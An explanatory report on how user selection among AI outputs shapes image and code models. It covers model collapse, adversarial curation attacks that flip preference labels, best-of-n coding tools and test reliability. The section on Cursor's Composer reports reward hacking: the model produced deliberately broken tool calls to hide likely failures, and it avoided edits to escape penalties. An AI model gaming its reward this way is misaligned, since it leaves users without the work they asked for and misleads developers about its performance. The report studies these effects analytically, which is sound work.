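Earlier studies found that models trained repeatedly on their own unselected outputs can lose quality and variety, a problem known as model collapse. The theorem gives reason to worry less about quality when users select the pictures, because their choices push the model towards pictures they like. This doesn't require anyone to define what makes a picture good or to train the users.

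However, "human preferences" in the paper's title means whatever determines the picks, which this report calls approval, as distinct from true value. People usually pick from small previews and may not notice a hand with six fingers until they enlarge the picture. The theorem applies to these mistaken picks too.

Suppose 10% of a model's pictures have such a flaw, and flawed pictures tend to have more dramatic poses. Users who miss the flaw pick a flawed picture over an unflawed one 60% of the time. If users choose between two pictures each time, the share of flawed pictures rises from 10% to 22% after five rounds of retraining and to 43% after ten. Average appeal rises in every round, so a developer who only tracks how much users like the pictures would see steady progress.

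### Hostile users

Some people may also pick bad pictures on purpose. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a company that pays people to go on a competitor's site and pick pictures the site's real users would dislike.

In the two-style example, hostile users who always pick B slow A's takeover if they make up less than a third of all users, and reverse it if they make up more. With 20% hostile users, A still wins 60% of mixed pairs. Wei and Zhang prove more generally that the pictures' average appeal to genuine users keeps rising if pictures that appeal to hostile users also tend to appeal to genuine ones. This is not guaranteed if the two kinds of appeal are negatively correlated.

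Their experiment on CIFAR-10 used a more efficient attack. Simulated users ranked the ten classes of picture, with airplanes first, automobiles second and trucks last. A picture scored 10 points for the best-liked class and 1 for the least-liked, so an even mix of classes would average 5.5. The attackers reversed the labels on the 20% of comparisons where doing so would cause the most damage. After one round, the average score was 6.36 with unaltered labels and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the various attacks, so the attacks cancelled most or all of the gain. After further rounds under attack, the generator produced mainly the classes users liked least.

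Reversing 20% of the labels at random did much less damage, though results varied considerably between runs. The targeted attack was so effective partly because a reward model trained on the labels selected the pictures. One false label could therefore affect many selections, whereas a hostile user who picks a picture directly adds only that picture.

Real photographs gave only partial protection, because they pulled the generator back towards the original mix of classes but not towards what users wanted. Wei and Zhang also warn that filtering out unusual choices may discard the honest choices of minorities.

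### Models that train on one another's pictures

Pictures that people post online can end up in the training data of any company's model. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train on a mixture of real data, their own outputs and each other's. They prove that both models settle into a stable state if each uses enough real data. The proof assumes that the training problem has a simple shape, which is generally not true for large neural networks, so the experiments are important evidence.

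In the main experiment, both models generated CIFAR-10 pictures, but one model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Zhang and colleagues raised the share of selected pictures in the first model's training data from 50% to 60%. This made its pictures more appealing to its own users as long as no more than 30% of its generated data came from the other model. Above 30%, adding selected pictures made the first model's output less appealing to its users, because many of those pictures matched the taste of the other model's users.

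Selection can backfire even when all the added pictures match the right taste. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which a text model writes captions for an image model, whose pictures also influence the captions. A change that would improve the captions on its own also alters the pictures, and the altered pictures make the captions worse than they were at the start. The case uses invented numbers and a strong connection between the models, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

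*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the analysis to any number of models but leaves out human selection. The more strongly the models are connected, the less generated data each can use without risking instability. Training on one another's outputs also makes the models more alike, so a user who dislikes one company's style may gain less by switching to another.

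### Users with different tastes

In the results so far, one taste always wins in the end, but *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that two can survive. In its model, two kinds of user take turns at random, with one kind making a share q of the picks. As their tastes become more distinct, the shares of the output that match each taste approach q and 1 − q. This outcome also maximizes a weighted product of the two groups' gains, which economists call a Nash bargaining solution. Each group's weight depends on how often it picks, so heavy users count for more than occasional ones.

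The proof assumes that tastes are fixed, that the two groups' favourites do not overlap, and that pictures neither group likes best become less common in every round. Most importantly, it assumes that users choose from so many pictures that each user can always find a favourite.

With a grid of four, a minority's favourites can still disappear. Suppose three quarters of users pick style A whenever the grid contains it, and the other quarter do the same for style B. When B's share b is small, the probability that a grid of K pictures contains one in style B is about K × b. Only the minority picks it, so B's share after retraining is about K × b / 4. B therefore recovers if grids have more than four pictures. With exactly four, it declines slowly, from 50% to 10% after five rounds and 5% after ten. With ten pictures per grid, B would settle at about 23%, close to the minority's share of users.

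Falahati and colleagues also tested their theory on CIFAR-10, with each taste favouring one class. The table shows how varied the classes were at the end, measured by entropy, which is 0 if all pictures belong to one class and 2.30 if all ten are equally common. It also shows FID, a standard score for how much the generated pictures as a group differ from real photographs, where lower is better.

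| Tastes doing the picking | Entropy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03 | 100.0 |
| Two, split 30/70 | 0.04 | 83.2 |
| Two, split 40/60 | 0.79 | 80.2 |
| Two, split 50/50 | 1.10 | 77.6 |
| Three, equal | 1.36 | 64.2 |
| Five, equal | 1.69 | 35.9 |

Variety increased with the number of equally common tastes. With a 30/70 split, however, the entropy was 0.04, which means that about 99% of the pictures belonged to a single class. If the minority's favourites had kept a 30% share, the entropy would have been at least 0.61. Falahati and colleagues describe this as a partial collapse towards the dominant taste. It suggests that the favourites of a 30% minority can almost disappear under practical conditions, even though the theory allows them to survive.

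Real users also change their minds and make mistakes. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) allows for raters who differ from one another and make random errors. It proves that a measure of average appeal still rises from round to round, and that mixing in reference data leads to a stable result if the number of candidates is unlimited.

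### Tastes that change with exposure

People may also come to like what they often see. Suppose users have no initial preference between styles A and B but are slightly more likely to pick whichever is more common, choosing A from a mixed pair with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is A's current share. If A starts at 50%, it stays there. If it starts at 55%, it reaches 90% after 11 rounds, and if it starts at 45%, it falls to 10% in the same time. A small initial difference unrelated to quality would lead the same users to opposite results.

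Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a general version of this process. After each round, users' tastes move a little towards the average features of the new model's pictures. If the model trains only on the pictures users pick, any picture with distinctive features can take over completely if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's outputs and users' tastes. With enough reference data in every round, the process has only one possible end state, regardless of where it starts.

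In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% within 20 rounds when the simulated users initially preferred airplanes. Cats came to dominate instead when the users initially preferred cats. With 90% real photographs in each round, all ten classes kept nearly equal shares in both cases.

These runs provide little evidence about changing tastes, however. Users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, and changing that rate mainly affected how fast tastes drifted. A strong, fixed preference for airplanes would have produced much the same result, as it did for Ferbach and colleagues. A better test would start with users who like all classes equally and give one class a small lead.

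The theorem about reference data also limits picked pictures far more strictly than the experiment suggests is necessary. At the preference strength used in the experiment, the theorem's condition would allow less than one picked picture in ten billion, yet the generator was stable with one in ten. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is a worst case and that developers can use more picks in practice.

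They also propose choosing the reference data to protect the kinds of images that users' picks would drive out. In one test, the training data was 67% picks and 33% real photographs, mostly of the classes at risk. Each of the four protected classes stayed above the target of 8% of the output. An even mix of real photographs missed the target for all four, even though it made up half of the training data. The tailored mix cost about 7% more than the even one under the prices they assumed, because photographs of the protected classes were more expensive.

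### How real training differs

No published study appears to have followed a commercial image generator through several rounds of training on the images its users picked. The experiments described here used small models and simulated users, and each differs from real training in ways that affect the result.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, airplanes could replace birds because no prompt specified what to draw. People who use an image generator normally do specify it. A user who types "bird" will still get a bird, so the loss of variety is more likely to affect what the prompt leaves open, such as style, lighting or a person's age and skin colour. These losses are harder to notice because every picture still matches its prompt.

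A click is also weaker evidence of taste than the choice rule assumes. In Midjourney's early versions, the U buttons enlarged a picture and used some of the computing time a customer had paid for. Midjourney says that since version 5 they only separate the picture from the grid, at no cost. People may therefore now click on pictures they care less about. A user who presses re-generate rejects all four pictures, but the choice rule always keeps one, so re-generating adds selection pressure that the theorems leave out.

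Tastes and judges also change between rounds. Meta, for example, collected new judgments for each version of its character chatbots. If one year's users favour bright colours and the next year's favour muted ones, the effects partly cancel out. The steady rise to 95% requires users to favour the same thing in five consecutive rounds, and each round involves training a new model.

Companies also filter the pictures. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a company that selects the training data before the public selects from the new model's outputs. If the company and the public share any favourites, only those survive. Otherwise, the only survivors are the company's favourites that the public likes best. Variety disappears faster when the two agree. The paper also proves that, when they disagree, no such process can simultaneously preserve both sides'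 separate favourites, give both sides equal influence and reach the same result from every starting point.

The most important difference is probably that developers mix users' picks with other data. If picks make up 5% of the training set and the rest is split evenly between styles A and B, style A settles at 50.7% instead of taking over. At 5%, the picks have almost no effect, good or bad.

This protection depends on the rest of the data not being influenced by earlier picks. Web collections increasingly include pictures that someone generated, chose and posted, so a new download may already lean towards style A. A developer who counts those pictures as human-made will underestimate the share of picks in the data. Pictures collected before image generators became common are a safer reference, but they include nothing recent.

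A developer could check for lost variety by sending the same thousand prompts to each new version of the model, generating 50 pictures per prompt and comparing the range of styles, settings and people. The pictures would have to be a random sample of the model's output, because users' favourites would look less varied even if the model had not changed.

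## Programmers who keep one of several AI attempts

A programmer choosing between four programs can run them as well as read them, while someone choosing between four pictures can only look at them. A program that gives wrong results fails the test, however convincing its code looks, so selection should work better for code than for pictures or chatbot answers, provided that the tests cover what matters.

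### Tools that run several attempts

In June 2025 OpenAI added best-of-n to Codex, its coding agent, so that users could "pick the best approach", according to the announcement quoted in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. Users can request one to four attempts, with one as the default, according to OpenAI's *Command line options*. A separate agent makes each attempt, and the programmer compares the proposed changes and applies one. In *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem*, Vaughan (2026) describes this choice as still manual in July 2026.

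Version 2.0 of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, could run up to eight agents on one prompt, each in its own copy of the code, according to Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*. Cursor 2.2 added an AI judge that compares the finished attempts, recommends one and explains why. A staff member said on the company's forum that the judge checks whether each solution is correct but does not specifically look for short code, good style or low cost. Cursor's *Worktrees*, part of the documentation for later versions, describes a command, /best-of-n, that gives one task to several models and lets the user choose the winner.

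Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on November 30, keeping many of its features. According to ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026), Grok Build's new main window can manage tens to hundreds of agents at once, though they may be working on different tasks.

Reading several versions of the same change is hard. One user complained on Cursor's forum that the agents sometimes produced very different file names and structures, which made the versions difficult to compare. In *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a Codex user describes pasting all four versions into a chat with GPT-5 and asking which one best fits the original request. A programmer who delegates the comparison this way depends even more on tests.

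### How a test changes the odds

Suppose a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The probability that ten attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so there is an 89% chance that at least one is right. A programmer who picks one of the ten at random will still be right only 20% of the time, while one who has a perfect test will be right 89% of the time.

Real tests let some wrong programs through. Suppose a test passes every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. If 20 of 100 attempts are right, all 20 pass, and so do 4 of the 80 wrong ones. So 4 of the 24 passing attempts are wrong.

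The test still cuts the error rate from 80% to 17%. Keeping the first attempt that passes applies 1.43 nats of selection pressure, about as much as choosing the best of ten by taste. The error rate falls so far because correct attempts pass 20 times as often as wrong ones.

Running more attempts does not lower the 17%. The table shows what happens if the programmer keeps one of the passing attempts at random.

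| Attempts | At least one is right | Programmer keeps a right one | Programmer keeps a wrong one | None passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 4% | 76% |
| 4 | 59% | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 10 | 89% | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 83% | 17% | almost 0% |

When the AI makes more attempts, fewer tasks end without a passing program, but more end with a wrong one. With ten attempts, a programmer who could always recognize a correct program among those that passed would solve 89% of tasks instead of 78%.

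*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a way to gain some of that difference by having an AI agent search for inputs on which the candidate programs are likely to give different results. If a problem has only one right answer and two passing programs disagree on an input, at least one is wrong, and the programmer can work out the right answer for that input. In one case, such an input exposed a faulty program that had passed all of a benchmark's tests.

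Tests can also reject good programs. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that an audit of the automatic checks for a set of programming tasks found 28 defects, of which 24 caused the checks to reject good work and only 2 caused them to accept bad work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. When a test rejects good programs, the programmer needs more attempts, and a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If the test in the example rejected half of the right attempts, 10 right and 4 wrong ones would pass, and the error rate among them would rise from 17% to 29%.

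### Why many attempts can backfire

The 89% figure holds only if the model has the same chance of success on every task. If it instead has a 40% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average success rate is still 20%, but the average chance that at least one of ten attempts is right falls to about 50%.

Repeated failures then suggest that the model cannot solve the task, in which case any program that passes is wrong. With the same test as before, a program that passes on the first attempt has a 17% chance of being wrong. That chance rises to 51% if four attempts fail and the fifth passes, and to 93% if nine fail and the tenth passes. A programmer who loses as much from a wrong program as they gain from a right one should stop after the fourth attempt, which is also Codex's limit.

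*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites two studies of repeated sampling. Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found that wrong programs that pass unit tests limit the accuracy of resampling, and that the best number of attempts is often small. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems with at least one right attempt keeps growing with the number of attempts, but the accuracy of choosing an attempt by majority vote or with a reward model levels off well below that share.

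Attempts by the same model also tend to resemble one another, as Vaughan notes, so four may contain the same mistake. Using several models should help. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *What's the point of multiple agents?* gives a similar reason for running different models on the same task, which is that they have different strengths.

### Code that passes the tests but is not good enough

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often experienced programmers reject code that has passed its tests. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. Nearly all the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

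The maintainers accepted about a third to half of the AI changes that passed. But they also rejected 32% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted, so some of their rejections reflect strictness or taste. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that roughly half of the passing AI changes were not good enough to adopt.

Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and further tests could catch many of these failures. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. These flaws matter to whoever maintains the code, and a programmer choosing among attempts that pass the tests would have to read them to notice the flaws.

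The figure is probably too pessimistic for current tools. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had one try each and could not respond to a reviewer. The maintainers also could not run the projects' usual automatic checks during their review. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures the best models' abilities, partly because of problems with its tests, so later benchmark scores would not settle the question.

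### How much review accepted code gets

Acceptance is a weaker check outside such studies. In autumn 2025, Willison searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for pull requests (proposed code changes) made with AI agents. People had accepted 84.2% of about 1.9 million from Codex and 61.5% of 247,000 from GitHub Copilot. These rates don't measure how many of the changes were correct or how carefully anyone checked them. They also leave out attempts that programmers discarded before submitting one.

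Some companies have started to leave more of the review to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its programmers' output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3.

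The number of reviewers grew more slowly, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers left written comments on only 21%, down from 39%. People therefore approved many changes without comment, much as Wen's evaluators had to approve programs they lacked the time to examine.

That company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and may be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the calculation was weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who submits AI code more than how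 reviewers treat it.

### Training on the suggestions programmers accept

A programmer's choice can also shape the next version of the model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trained Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while someone types. Users press the Tab key to accept a suggestion, and the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

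In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average. This equals p − 0.25, so training teaches the model to stay silent when p is below 25%. (The actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on whether more could follow it.)

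The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions. But the reward also trains the model to withhold useful suggestions that people seldom accept. For example, a warning about a security hole that only one user in ten would act on has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model learns not to show it.

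Cursor later applied similar training to Composer, a model that edits whole projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turned users' responses into rewards and could release a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, users kept 2.28% more of the edits made by Composer 1.5 and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

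The model also learned to exploit gaps in the reward:

- Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which a call was invalid. On tasks where it was likely to fail, the model learned to produce a broken call, so the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward.

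The Tab and Composer models both avoided penalties by doing less. That was the intended result for Tab, since unwanted suggestions are distracting, but Composer's users had asked it to do work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder to get away with when real users are involved than in a simulated task, and that each attempt effectively becomes a bug report. This is reasonable for failures that users or the company can see, such as a broken tool call or a fall in the number of edits, which are easy to measure. But a user may keep code that has a hidden security hole, and the reward then goes up. Cursor also runs each new version through its own benchmarks before release, which can catch some errors that users miss.

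Replacing users with tests does not remove the problem. To train a later model, Cursor had an agent delete features from existing projects, then rewarded the model for restoring them so that the projects' tests passed. *Composer 2.5* reports that creating such tasks on a large scale can lead the model to game the reward in unexpected ways.

### What happens after the code is accepted

Programmers who judge an attempt by reading it can revise that judgment once the code is in use. The program may crash a week later, or a colleague may have to rewrite it. Such evidence can correct some of the overrating that comes from picking the best-looking attempt.

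Cursor collects some of this evidence. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a measure called Keep Rate, the share of an agent's code that is still in the project after fixed periods of time. For a second measure, a language model reads the user's next messages and treats moving on to another feature as a sign of success and pasting in an error report as a sign of failure. Keep Rate can account for code that a programmer accepts hastily and later removes but, like Chai's retry label, it misses faults that nobody notices. It may also penalize good code that a programmer removes because the plan has changed.

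He and colleagues looked at reverts, changes that undo an earlier change. As output doubled, the share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the company's code within 7 or 14 days. If AI had caused a lot of obviously broken code, reverts should have risen, so this is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

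The number of reverts can rise even when their share of pull requests does not. He and colleagues estimate that, at the usage level of April 2026, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts as before. A team that used to make 1,000 pull requests, including 20 reverts, would now make 1,800, including 28. The share would fall from 2% to 1.6%, but the team would have eight more failures to deal with. Bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall, but the available data could not show whether they repaired old faults or new AI-written ones.

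The share of changes that are reverted also depends on how often people find faults. If 10% of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert a fifth of those, 2% of all changes are reverted. If the share of faulty changes then doubles to 20%, but less careful review halves the fraction caught and reverted, the result is still 2%. Nobody has shown that this happened at the company, but human review did become much thinner over the same period. Developers may also repair a faulty change without reverting it, particularly once other code depends on it.

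Reverts therefore correct the first judgment mainly when a fault appears quickly and someone traces it to the change that caused it. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts and follow-up fixes miss undetected defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Their data also do not show whether developers compared several attempts before submitting one, so the study tests the quality of accepted AI code in general, not the benefit of choosing among attempts.

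A company could test that benefit by saving the attempts its programmers reject. Some months later, engineers who had not seen any of the attempts would write new tests for the same tasks and run them on every attempt. The new tests should not come from bugs users had found in the chosen attempts, because those attempts would then be certain to fail. If the chosen attempts passed no more often than rejected ones that had also passed the original tests, the programmers' choices would not have improved correctness beyond what the original tests did.
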